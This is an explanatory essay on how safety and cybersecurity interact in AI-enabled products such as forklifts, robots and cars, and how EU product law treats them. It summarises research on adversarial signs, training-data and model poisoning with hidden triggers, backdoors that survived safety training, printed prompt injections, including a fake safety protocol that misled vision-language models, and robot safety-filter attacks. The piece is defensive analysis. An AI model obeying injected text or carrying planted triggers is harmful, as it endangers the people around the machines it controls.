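# Cybersecurity and safety in AI-enabled systems, and how EU law can connect them

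## What safety and cybersecurity mean in a system with AI

Engineers build safety and cybersecurity into machines, vehicles, medical devices and other products, and regulators check both. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Cybersecurity, often just called "security", means protection of a system, its data and its users against unauthorised access, manipulation and disruption. The two developed as separate disciplines with separate standards. A factory's safety engineer works from IEC 61508, which covers control electronics that must not fail dangerously, while a security engineer in the same factory works from IEC 62443, which covers keeping intruders out of industrial control systems. Software and network connections have since made both engineers responsible for the same parts, and in a growing number of products one of those parts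 is an AI model. Whether EU law treats their work as one job or two affects what a manufacturer must test, who checks the result and who has to act when something goes wrong.

Both definitions are wider than they look. ISO/IEC Guide 51, from which the writers of safety standards take their vocabulary, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on how Chinese engineers translate the two words, summarises it. No cause appears in that definition. A crushed foot counts against a machine's safety whether a worn cable or a saboteur brought it about. On the other side, the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) extends cybersecurity to the protection of "other persons affected by cyber threats", which takes in a passer-by who has never touched the system. A cyber threat, under the same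 act, is any "circumstance, event or action" that could damage a network or harm people, and the wording does not ask for an attacker. (The Commission proposed a replacement for the act in January 2026.)

### A forklift with a camera

The other basic terms are easier to pin down on an example. Picture a warehouse forklift that brakes by itself when a person steps in its way. Six of its parts matter here:

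- a camera on the mast, which takes several images a second;
- a model, trained on labelled photographs, which gives each image a score for how likely it is to contain a person;
- a controller, the on-board computer that sends a brake command when the score passes a threshold;
- the brake;
- a network link to the software that manages the warehouse's trucks;
- an update channel, through which the manufacturer installs new versions of the model and the control software.

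The forklift is an AI-enabled system: a product or installation in which an AI component influences what the whole does. Its automatic braking is a safety function, meaning a function whose purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. (The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has a related term of its own, "safety component".)

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, here a truck rolling towards a person with no brake command on the way. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, defines it as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". That wording suits a saw blade better than a camera that fails to detect a person, but the two definitions are close enough. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as an update channel that accepts any file without checking who signed it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, locate such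 weaknesses in a system's design, its implementation, its handling of data or the place where it operates.

The camera, model, controller and brake together carry out the safety function. The network link and the update channel play no part in stopping the truck, so a safety engineer who draws only the braking chain will leave them out, even though both connect to the controller.

### One missed person, two causes

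The two fields are usually distinguished by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering malicious acts. Lin and colleagues base their definitions on this distinction, and Karanikas (2018) traces it through earlier work on transport and industry. It is a sensible starting point, but the forklift example shows where it fails.

The model may miss a person because dust has covered the lens, or because someone has broken into the link between camera and controller and altered the image. The hazard and the injury are the same in both cases. In *Railway safety and security*, Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander (2017) found a similar parallel in the terminology of the two fields. When they drew each field's standard terms as a chain of causes, the two chains had the same structure.

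Accidents and attacks differ in how their likelihood can be estimated. A warehouse can measure how fast dust settles, and that rate does not depend on whether anyone is in the aisle. Suppose dirt blinds a camera for one minute in every thousand. If a second camera gets dirty independently of the first, both are blind together for only one minute in a million, which is why engineers duplicate parts. This calculation does not apply to an intruder who reaches both cameras over the same network and chooses when to blind them. The likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to carry it out, what access they have, and how much skill and money it takes, none of which can be reduced to a stable rate.

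Accidental faults and attacks also need different remedies. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message corrupted in transit. To detect random noise, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. An attacker can easily defeat this by changing the message and attaching a new checksum to match. Detecting the attacker's change takes a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but requires a secret key to compute. For the forklift, a wiper, a cleaning schedule and a test for blurred images deal with the dust, while the altered image calls for an authenticated link.

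In a third case, an angry employee smears grease on the lens. The usual distinction assigns this to security because it is malicious, but the test for blurred images works against it and cryptography is useless. The right remedy depends on how the harm happens, while intent mostly helps an engineer estimate how likely it is. Sorting causes by intent is therefore still useful, but it is a poor way to decide which team should look at a hazard.

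Zhao cites another distinction from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, who define safety as concerning harm the system does to its environment and security as concerning harm the environment does to the system. Under these definitions, the altered image is first a security problem and then a safety problem, which seems right. It also means that neither the security team nor the safety team is responsible for the whole event.

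Regulators can react very differently to the same hazard, such as a wrong dose from an infusion pump, depending on whether an attack or an accident causes it. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration warned hospitals against using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, a year after a researcher had shown that an attacker could change its dosage settings over WiFi. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, a study for the European Commission, call the response striking, because accidents with pumps had killed patients without leading to recalls. As far as they could tell, the agency had never recalled a pump for confusing controls, although on some variants of one model the keys for raising and lowering the dose were in different places.

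German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. Spanish (*seguridad*) and Italian (*sicurezza*) do the same, as Leverett and colleagues point out, and Spiekermann adds Portuguese and Swedish. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, still had to state that the first referred to accidents and the second to malice. Specialists within one field rarely notice the problem. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that it causes difficulty where several disciplines meet, because the meaning of both words varies considerably with context.

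Zhao, whose language also has a single word for safety and security, gives an example of the problem this can cause. A developer argues that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every listed hazard. But an attacker could bypass the signature check on updates and install software that changes the threshold at which the car reacts to sensor readings. Reviewers who read of a "safety problem" may ask only whether the hazard list is complete, and never ask for evidence that the signature check works. The forklift also has a threshold and an update channel.

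### Four relations between requirements

If the two fields share hazards, their requirements will affect one another. The standard classification of how goes back to Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)*. It has four entries:

- Conditional dependency: one requirement can hold only if the other does. The forklift brakes reliably for people only as long as no outsider can replace its model through the update channel.
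- Mutual reinforcement: meeting one requirement helps to meet the other. A log of every software change helps an investigator to explain a near miss, and it also exposes tampering.
- Antagonism: the requirements conflict. A locked door keeps burglars out and traps people in a fire, the stock example in Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*.
- Independence: neither affects the other. The steel guard over the driver's head and the password on the shift roster have nothing to do with each other.

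Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, put this list into a form that a computer can check. An analyst writes down conditions that mark a state of the system as safe or unsafe, and others that mark it as secure or insecure. The safety degree of a state is Δa = a − ã, where a is the number of "safe" conditions the state satisfies and ã is the number of "unsafe" ones. The security degree Δe is calculated the same way. A change to the system is reinforcing if one degree rises and the other does not fall, and conflicting if one rises and the other falls.

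The definition is clear, but it counts a change as reinforcement even when the change improves safety and leaves security unchanged. Most people would call safety and security independent in that case. Counting conditions also gives each the same weight, so a lost log entry can offset a working brake unless the analyst chooses the conditions carefully.

In their worked example, a pipeline has pressure sensors, a pump and a valve, and both the pump and the valve must shut off when a reading is abnormal. If attackers jam the connections, the normal shutdown fails, so safety depends on security. A backup response can still protect the pipe, but if a security patch accidentally blocks that response too, a security measure is working against safety. The example shows two of the four relations. These relations hold between particular requirements in particular circumstances, so it makes little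 sense to ask which one holds between safety and security in general.

The labels are also hard to apply in practice. Kolb and colleagues reviewed fourteen methods for modelling accidents and attacks together and found that none had a dedicated construct for these interactions, whose exact nature they describe as "still ill-understood".

### How EU product law works

EU law follows a common pattern for most of these products. A good example is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

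Legislators first set essential requirements, which are mandatory goals that leave the design to the manufacturer. One requires that software and data on which a machine's compliance depends be adequately protected against "accidental or intentional corruption", which covers both accidents and attacks. The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment, which involves identifying the hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the injuries could be, and then removing the hazards or reducing the risk.

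Goals of this kind are too general to build from, so European standardisation organisations write technical standards that fill in the detail. A harmonised standard is one that such an organisation adopts at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it has to show by other means that the product complies.

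Before a product is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The manufacturer can assess many products alone, but for others it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and may sell the product throughout the Union. National market surveillance authorities check products on the market and can order a correction, a withdrawal from the supply chain or a recall from users.

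A product's category determines who checks it. In the regulation's text of May 2026, an ordinary forklift is on neither list of riskier machinery, so its manufacturer assesses it alone. A supplier who sells a person detector separately may do the same, provided that harmonised standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission) cover all the relevant requirements and the supplier follows them. But a notified body must always examine systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer who trains the braking model once and freezes it before sale can argue that it does not evolve, and if the argument succeeds, the outside check may no longer be compulsory.

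A connected forklift with an AI model can also come under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Where several laws each require a declaration, the manufacturer draws up a single one that lists them all. This combines the paperwork but does not by itself combine the assessments behind it.

### What AI adds

Little of this is new. In 2017, Leverett and colleagues told the Commission that safety engineers would have to learn about security, and security engineers about safety, and they were writing about ordinary software. A forklift that relied on a laser scanner and a few hundred lines of code would raise most of the same questions.

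An engineer can state the scanner's rule, though, which is to stop if anything comes closer than two metres. Nobody wrote such a rule for the camera model. Training adjusted a very large number of internal values until the scores matched the labels on the photographs, and no reviewer can tell from those values what the model counts as a person. The model can therefore fail for a reason other than dust or an intruder. Even when the lens is clean, nobody has attacked the system and every part works as designed, it can miss a worker crouching behind a pallet because hardly anyone crouched in the training photographs. Zhao makes the same point about vehicles, where a perception system with no hardware fault can be unsafe solely because its performance is limited. Learning from data also gives an attacker another way to interfere, since anyone who can tamper with the training photographs can affect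 what the model later misses.

Errors of this sort are hard to predict. Testing a system on a hundred thousand images gives its error rate on similar images, but does little to predict which new images it will get wrong. A low error rate may be good enough when the only concern is accidents. But an attacker can search for images that cause errors, and so may be able to exploit at any time a weakness that would appear by chance only once in several years.

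A flaw in the model is also present in every truck that runs the same version, whereas a worn brake pad endangers only one truck, and pads wear out at different times. If a popular new safety vest confuses the model, trucks in every warehouse that buys the vest will start failing to detect people in the same week. An attacker who finds an image that fools one truck can probably use it against the whole fleet. An intruder who gained control of the update channel could corrupt ten thousand trucks overnight, as quickly as the manufacturer can use it to repair them.

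## How a security failure becomes a safety failure

An attack on a forklift injures someone only if several conditions are met. The attacker must first gain access to some part of the truck or influence what it takes in, for instance by placing something in front of its camera. The attacker must then use this to change an input, the model or a command. The change must put the truck in a hazardous state, the safety function must fail to end that state, and a person must be in the way. A safeguard at any of these steps can prevent the injury.

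| Step | On the forklift | What can break the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| Access or influence | An intruder logs in to the warehouse network, or a visitor sticks a printed pattern on a pallet | Passwords, separate networks, control over who enters the aisles |
| Changed input, model or command | The image, the model file or the speed command differs from what it should be | Authenticated links, signed updates, checks on training data |
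| Hazardous state | The truck rolls towards a person | Lanes closed to pedestrians, low speed near people |
| Safety function does not act | The controller sends no brake command | A second detector of another kind, with its own connection to the brake |
| Harm | The truck hits the person | A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the drive, room to step aside |

Security teams mostly work on access and on the integrity of inputs, models and commands, while safety engineers work on what happens afterwards. Safeguards late in the chain work whatever the cause of the failure, provided an attacker cannot switch them off. A signature check stops only attacks that arrive as updates, but a walking-pace speed limit helps whether the model missed a person because of an intruder, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar vest. If the speed limit exists only as a setting in the controller, an attacker who takes over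 the controller can remove it.

On the forklift, one altered image is enough to cause two of the steps, because it both keeps the truck moving and prevents the brake command. Many industrial plants separate the control system from the safety system, so an attacker has to defeat each one.

### Triton and the route through the network

A plant that processes oil or chemicals usually has two sets of controllers. One set runs the process, opening valves and setting temperatures. The other, the safety instrumented system, shuts the process down when a pressure or temperature passes a limit. An attacker who controls only the valves can halt production but should not be able to burst a vessel, because the safety system will act first.

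In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system itself at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They worked their way through the plant's network to the computer engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' program. The controllers had a key switch that blocks reprogramming when set to "run", but the key was in the "program" position. The attack failed because some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. *Incorporating occupational safety and health in the assessment of cybersecurity risks*, a discussion paper from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, lists Triton among the attacks that endanger human life, and notes that it failed.

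The attackers had reached the safety function but had not yet caused a hazard. If the malware had stayed hidden, the plant would have kept running normally, but nothing would have stopped it if the pressure later rose, whether because of the attackers or an ordinary fault. Disabling a safety function is hard to notice because it does no immediate harm, but a later fault can then cause an accident.

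Triton involved no AI, but attackers can also reach robots that do use AI through the network, sometimes with much less effort. In December 2025, researchers from the Chinese security firm Darknavy presented their work on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. According to heise online's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, they took control of a G1 by radio without the pairing password, because the link had no encryption and only very weak authentication. Unitree answered that only the next generation of hardware could close the gap. In a separate demonstration, the researchers altered the robot's built-in software so that it punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes another flaw, in how Unitree machines set up their wireless connection, that might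 let one compromised robot infect others within Bluetooth range.

The demonstration with the dummy shows that altered software can make a robot move dangerously. However, the researchers had physical access to the robot when they altered it, and heise online does not report that anyone combined the two demonstrations to trigger a punch remotely.

### Altered signs and real cars

AI adds ways for a security failure to become a safety failure, and these often begin without a break-in to the system. Anyone who can place an object in view of a camera can influence the model that processes its images. Authenticating the link between camera and controller protects against images altered in transit, but it does not help here, because the camera accurately records the scene that the attacker has altered.

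In the classic case, researchers have designed stickers that make a model fail to detect a stop sign that any driver would recognise. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool the recognition system of one commercial car. Most other work tested only research models, so it did not show whether the attacks would work on cars that people buy.

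In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign and tested them on four current car models from leading brands. Carmakers keep their recognition models secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two publicly available ones and hoped the effect would carry over. They then drove towards altered stop signs and speed limit signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, three times for each combination of car, sign and attack. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two worked in every run, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed against one model were tried on another.

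Wang and colleagues found one likely reason: three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it. A sign that was visible for one second was still in memory after a minute out of sight. Nobody had designed this feature against attackers, but it means that an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the car looks. If the attack works nine times out of ten and the car takes ten independent looks on its approach, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a nonexistent sign, since one mistaken look is enough. Even if that attack works only one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten looks is about 65%.

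Memory cannot explain all of these results. The only car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. One of the two successful attacks had carried over less than 20% of the time in its original paper, yet it fooled this car every time. A laboratory success rate can therefore be too high or too low for a given product, and the only way to find out which is to test the product.

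Wang and colleagues also measured an outcome short of a collision. They counted an attack as successful when the car failed to display the sign at the moment the driver needed it. A driver watching the road would still have seen a stop sign with stickers on it, but a vehicle with no driver lacks that last safeguard.

### Poisoned data and tampered models

An attacker can also interfere long before the product is in use, by planting false examples in a model's training data. The most frequently cited medical example is an experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital group behind the study, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to make harmful medical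 output significantly more likely. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an increase of 4.8%, with scores on standard benchmarks unchanged.

The effect is modest, but the unchanged scores are a problem for anyone who relies on testing before purchase. A hospital that compared a clean and a poisoned model on the usual tests would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. The team did catch 91.9% of the harmful statements with a separate program that compared the model's output with a database of established medical relationships. The program's precision was 81.3%, so nearly one alarm in five was false. Such a check can flag a false statement whether it comes from an attacker or from an ordinary error. However, the study measured harmful text, which would injure someone only if a doctor or patient failed to catch the error.

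In a robot, the model's output is movement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. They poisoned 1% of the recorded demonstrations from which the models learn, so that a particular object in view would trigger the robot to carry out a different task from the one in its instructions. In simulation, across four models, the robots completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time when the trigger was present. Without it, they performed their normal tasks almost as well as clean models did, losing about three to four percentage points. In trials on a real robot, the trigger could also redirect a whole sequence of movements.

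The method of Huang and colleagues requires control over training as well as the 1% of poisoned data, because it trains separate sets of added parameters on the clean and the poisoned examples and merges them afterwards. Two earlier methods, which mix poisoned examples into ordinary training, achieved average success rates of only 8% to 18% with the same share of poisoned data. The high success rates are therefore stronger evidence of the risk from a dishonest or compromised model supplier than of the risk from an outsider who can only add a few recordings to a shared dataset.

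A supplier of that kind may not need poisoned data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights, the internal values set by training, could plant false medical facts while the model performed as before on other biomedical tasks. A buyer also cannot count on further training to remove such a change. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite research at the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety training.

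This limits how far a signed update can protect the forklift. The signature proves that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. If the manufacturer built the detector on a model that somebody had already tampered with, the signature will still be valid. Goh and colleagues therefore want developers to document where a model and its data came from, and security teams to verify this and test for hidden triggers before use. Once the model is in use, they rely on limits to what it may do and on human approval for high-impact actions. Human approval suits a change to a patient's medication list, but a forklift has to brake within a fraction of a second, so it needs an automatic safeguard instead.

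### Instructions in plain sight

Some newer robots use a language model to decide what to do next. The model receives the operator's command as text and the surroundings as images, and it may treat words in the images as commands too. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text that it should treat only as data.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack with printed signs on several research systems. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases on a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% on a driving system and 72.8% on a drone looking for a place to land. On a small real vehicle, the best results were at least 87%. These rates depend on how the sign is designed. When the driving system detected pedestrians crossing, it correctly decided to stop despite signs that read "Go Onward" and "Proceed". It went ahead only after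 the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. Their method searches systematically for the most effective wording and appearance, and the attacker must be able to query the model many times beforehand.

Attacks that use ordinary notes succeed less often. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. A paper note on the table carried one of 20 misleading messages, or a harmless greeting as a control. Over 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Messages written as official instructions worked on all three models, including a fake safety protocol with an instruction to avoid the correct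 basket.

No robot arm moved in this experiment, and the worst outcome was a banana in the wrong basket. All three models are also older than those on the market at the end of 2026. The percentages will not carry over to a current robot. The underlying problem will last longer, because warehouses are full of genuine signs that a robot ought to obey. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene, or masking the text before the model sees it, reduced the attacks substantially, but neither method suits a robot that has to read labels to do its job.

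Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, needed no deception at all. They studied safety filters, which sit between the program that plans a robot's movements and the motors, and correct any movement that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. A typical filter calculates a safety index such as

φ = d_min − d − k·v,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed, v the speed at which the distance is growing (negative when the robot approaches) and k a constant. When φ rises above zero, the filter must choose movements that make it fall at a set rate, the escape rate. But slowing down already lowers φ, even while the arm is still moving towards the obstacle. If the arm arrives fast and the escape rate is low, the filter does exactly what it should and the arm hits the obstacle anyway. If the escape rate is very high, the motors may be unable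 to deliver it, and the filter finds no permitted movement at all.

An attacker can exploit this by asking the robot to make a harmless detour on the way to its goal. Bao and colleagues looked for cases where the robot could complete the original task and the detour separately, but failed at the original task after making the detour. In simulation, they found at least one such case for each of seven common filters. They then reproduced one randomly chosen case per filter on a real Unitree G1. In the case they describe in detail, the robot's arm struck the obstacle even though the filter had engaged. Raising the escape rate at first defeated this attack, but raising it further made the attack work again.

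Their attacker has to know the filter and its settings, the position of the obstacles, and the task that the robot is about to perform. The real-world tests used fixed obstacles and only the upper body, and Bao and colleagues cannot say how common such situations are. But within scenarios that they had selected as vulnerable, intermediate goals chosen at random caused a failure in 35.2% of attempts. Their automated search found 1.86 times as many attacks as random choice did. The failure rate for random goals is high, and it means that a well-meaning user could cause the same collision by accident, so the flaw would be worth fixing even if nobody attacked the robot.

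### "If it is not secure, it is not safe"

Security engineers often sum up this chain in a slogan: if it is not secure, it is not safe. As an argument, the slogan needs four premises:

1. An insecure system has a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit.
2. Exploiting it allows the attacker to bring about a hazard.
3. Nothing out of the attacker's reach will keep the hazard from causing harm.
4. An attack is likely enough, given how bad the harm would be, to make the risk unacceptable.

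Nearly every complex product has exploitable vulnerabilities, including products that most people would call secure. If a single vulnerability were enough to make a product unsafe, hardly any connected product would be safe, and the word "safe" would no longer help anyone choose between them.

Many vulnerabilities create no hazard on their own. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, and his main findings were about data. The robot sent sound, images and details of its own state to outside servers without telling its user, and it protected its configuration files with fixed keys that allow anyone who recovers them to decrypt the files offline. These flaws seriously affect the owner's privacy but do not directly control the robot's movements. They can still matter for safety, because they can help an attacker prepare. Bao and colleagues describe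 an attacker who learns the settings of the safety filter by buying the same robot and analysing its software, and poorly protected files make that easier. Whether a leak matters for safety depends on what an attacker could do with the information.

A mechanical limit can still work after every other protection has failed. If a forklift's bumper cuts the drive through a direct electrical connection, no network message can stop it from working. A syringe pump cannot deliver more than the syringe contains. But such limits are available only where the device can do its job without enough force, speed or medicine to injure someone. An insulin pump's reservoir holds several days' supply, so its size does not protect the patient from an overdose. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) cites research showing that the dose can be manipulated. A forklift has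 to move heavy loads, and its bumper protects a person's foot only if the truck is moving slowly enough to stop before the bumper is fully compressed.

The likelihood of an attack remains the least certain of the four points. None of the experiments described above injured anyone, and none of the incident reports documents an injury from an attack on an AI component. Mayoral-Vilches quotes earlier researchers who knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid robot. Even for ordinary software, few cases of harm are documented. EU-OSHA mentions a 2014 attack that shut down the furnace of a German steel plant and put workers in danger. It also describes a woman in Germany who died in 2020 on the way to a more distant hospital after ransomware had closed the emergency department of a closer one. Prosecutors concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

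This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack on a model can look exactly like an ordinary mistake. An attacker can put up a sign and remove it after the collision, a poisoned model can pass its tests, and an attack made through a series of requests leaves only those requests in the logs. Investigators who did not suspect an attack would probably attribute the injury to the model. Regulators have also acted without waiting for injuries. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration recalled about 465,000 pacemakers because of security vulnerabilities, according to EU-OSHA. Even a small chance of an attack may be unacceptable when a patient's heartbeat depends on the device.

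The slogan is therefore too broad as a statement about whole products, but a narrower version is sound. If a safety function relies on a part that an attacker can reach, and has no independent limit as a backup, nobody can show that the product is safe without also showing that the part is secure. This applies to the forklift's brake if only the camera model detects people. EU-OSHA similarly wants employers to assess cyber risks and risks to workers together.

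A secure system can still be unsafe. In August 2026 a Unitree humanoid robot demonstrating martial arts at a museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) mentions no attacker. A barrier between the robot and the audience probably would have protected her, even if an attacker had been controlling the robot, but better encryption would not have.

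## How a safety failure becomes a security failure

A fault can also give an attacker a way in, or have the effect of an attack when there is no attacker. Suppose the forklift's controller loses contact with the camera. The forklift stops, and the controller opens a remote connection so that one of the manufacturer's technicians can look for the cause. The forklift no longer endangers anyone, but it now accepts commands from outside the warehouse.

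### A safety check that opens a way in

Stopping the truck and opening the connection are both safety responses, meaning what designers have a system do when it detects a fault. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, developed a method for finding responses that give an attacker new access. It combines three diagrams that engineers normally draw separately:

- an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder can take from one computer to the next;
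- a fault tree, which shows how small faults combine into a large one;
- an event tree, which lists in order the checks and protections that follow a fault, and what happens if each one succeeds or fails.

Podder and colleagues write all three in one vocabulary of true-or-false facts, such as "the workstation is online". Every step, whether an attack, a fault or a safety check, requires certain facts beforehand and changes others. If s is the set of facts that are true now, and it includes everything the step requires, the step produces a new set

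s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add,

where del contains the facts that stop being true and add those that become true. An attack can therefore supply a fact that a fault requires, and a safety check can supply a fact that an attack requires. To learn whether an intruder can cause a disaster, an analyst looks for a sequence of steps that ends in it. Planning programs, a long-established kind of AI software, can search for such sequences automatically. Podder and colleagues prove that this search covers every path in the combined model, though it can't find anything that the analysts left out of the model.

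They tried the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant commonly used as a benchmark. They connected the simulation to virtual versions of the operators' display, the controller, a firewall between the office and plant networks, and the engineering workstation used to inspect and change the controller's program. They took the model's 32 faults and about 190 checks and protections from safety documentation. The attacker started with access to the office network and could exploit only known vulnerabilities.

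With only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner found a way for the attacker to get through the firewall to the controller and make the reactor pressure fall, but no way to get from there to a rupture. When Podder and colleagues added the event trees, it found a 19-step path to a rupture. In that path, the operators see an alarm and follow their procedure, which requires them to inspect the controller's program from the engineering workstation. The workstation had been off the network, but once it is online, the attacker can use it to load a corrupted program with a false pressure setting. The operators may think that the plant has recovered while the fault escalates until the reactor ruptures.

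Podder and colleagues replayed the steps on the test bench, and the simulated pressure rose past its limit. Skipping the inspection removed the attack path, but it would also keep the operators from learning whether someone had altered the controller's program. Isolating the workstation during the inspection is a better solution. With that change in the model, the attacker's plan failed because the attacker could not find the workstation.

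The study shows that a correct safety procedure can create an opening, but it covers only one simulated plant and does not show how common such openings are. The comparison with older methods is also less impressive than it seems, because without the event trees nothing in the model ever switched the workstation on. An analyst who assumed that the workstation might be online at any time would probably have found the attacker's path to it with an ordinary attack graph. In the path that the planner found, an attack causes the first fault. A worn-out sensor would presumably lead to the same inspection and expose the same workstation, but an attacker would have to be in the network already to take advantage of it.

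The Triton attackers also went through an engineering workstation, so such computers are realistic targets, but this does not show that safety checks expose them in practice. Finding out would take little computing time, since the planner needed only 0.8 seconds for the whole plant. The harder part is describing the same things in the same terms across safety manuals, network plans and lists of vulnerabilities, which experts still have to do by hand.

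### A safe stop as a means of disruption

Most vehicles respond to a problem by stopping, because a stationary vehicle rarely hits anyone. But anyone who can trigger this response can take the vehicle out of service. In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an activist group that opposed the expansion of driverless taxis in San Francisco, began placing traffic cones on the taxis' hoods. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group published a video showing how to do it. According to the public broadcaster KQED, a car with a cone on its hood flashes its lights and stays where it is until someone removes the cone. The group did this dozens of times within a few months.

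Since Waymo began its service in Denver in September 2026, a man there has used traffic cones to trap its cars. He pulls up in front of a Waymo, surrounds it with cones, which the car treats as marking a no-go area, and throws eggs at it (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Police put the number of incidents at around 30 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). The total cost to the company was about $2,000. Prosecutors declined to press charges, and their spokesman said they did not believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage.

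The activists and the man in Denver disrupted the service without breaking into any software, and the cars behaved as their designers intended. But security includes protection against disruption, and these people could cause it whenever they liked. Passwords and encryption do not prevent this. A human driver would get out and move the cone, which a driverless car cannot do. The San Francisco cases are clearer evidence of this weakness because a single cone was enough, whereas the man in Denver also blocked the road with his own car, which would have held up a human driver too.

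Stopping may not even be safe for the people inside the car. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports on vandalism that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger". A passenger in that position needs the car to drive away.

The forklift could be disrupted in the same way. A life-sized cardboard figure placed where two main aisles cross could stop every truck that approaches. As with the remembered traffic signs, faking a detection is easier than preventing one, because a single misread image may be enough to trigger the brake.

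This route has the best evidence from actual use, since people have repeatedly used cones to stop commercial vehicles on public roads. The damage so far has been minor, and each incident required someone to be there in person. Someone who could trigger the stops remotely might halt a whole fleet at once, but these incidents are not evidence that anyone can.

### Insecure code and agents that exceed their authority

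An AI component can also compromise security through its own mistakes. The best-measured case is software written by coding agents, which are language models that can read, change and run the code of a whole project. Suppose the forklift's manufacturer asks such an agent for a routine that unpacks update files. The routine handles every ordinary update correctly, but a specially prepared file can make it write outside the intended folder and overwrite the brake settings. The agent's mistake has created a vulnerability that an attacker could later exploit, even though nobody attacked the agent itself.

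Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed the code around 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six AI models to write the missing code. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks: writing a function, writing one or more whole files, and writing a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked. But even the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the test attacks in only 25.1% of the 450 tasks.

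The models did best on memory-handling errors, where careful programming is the main defence. They almost never prevented information leaks, which requires deciding who may see what. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of tasks GPT-5.6-Sol solved from 24.7% to 46.2%.

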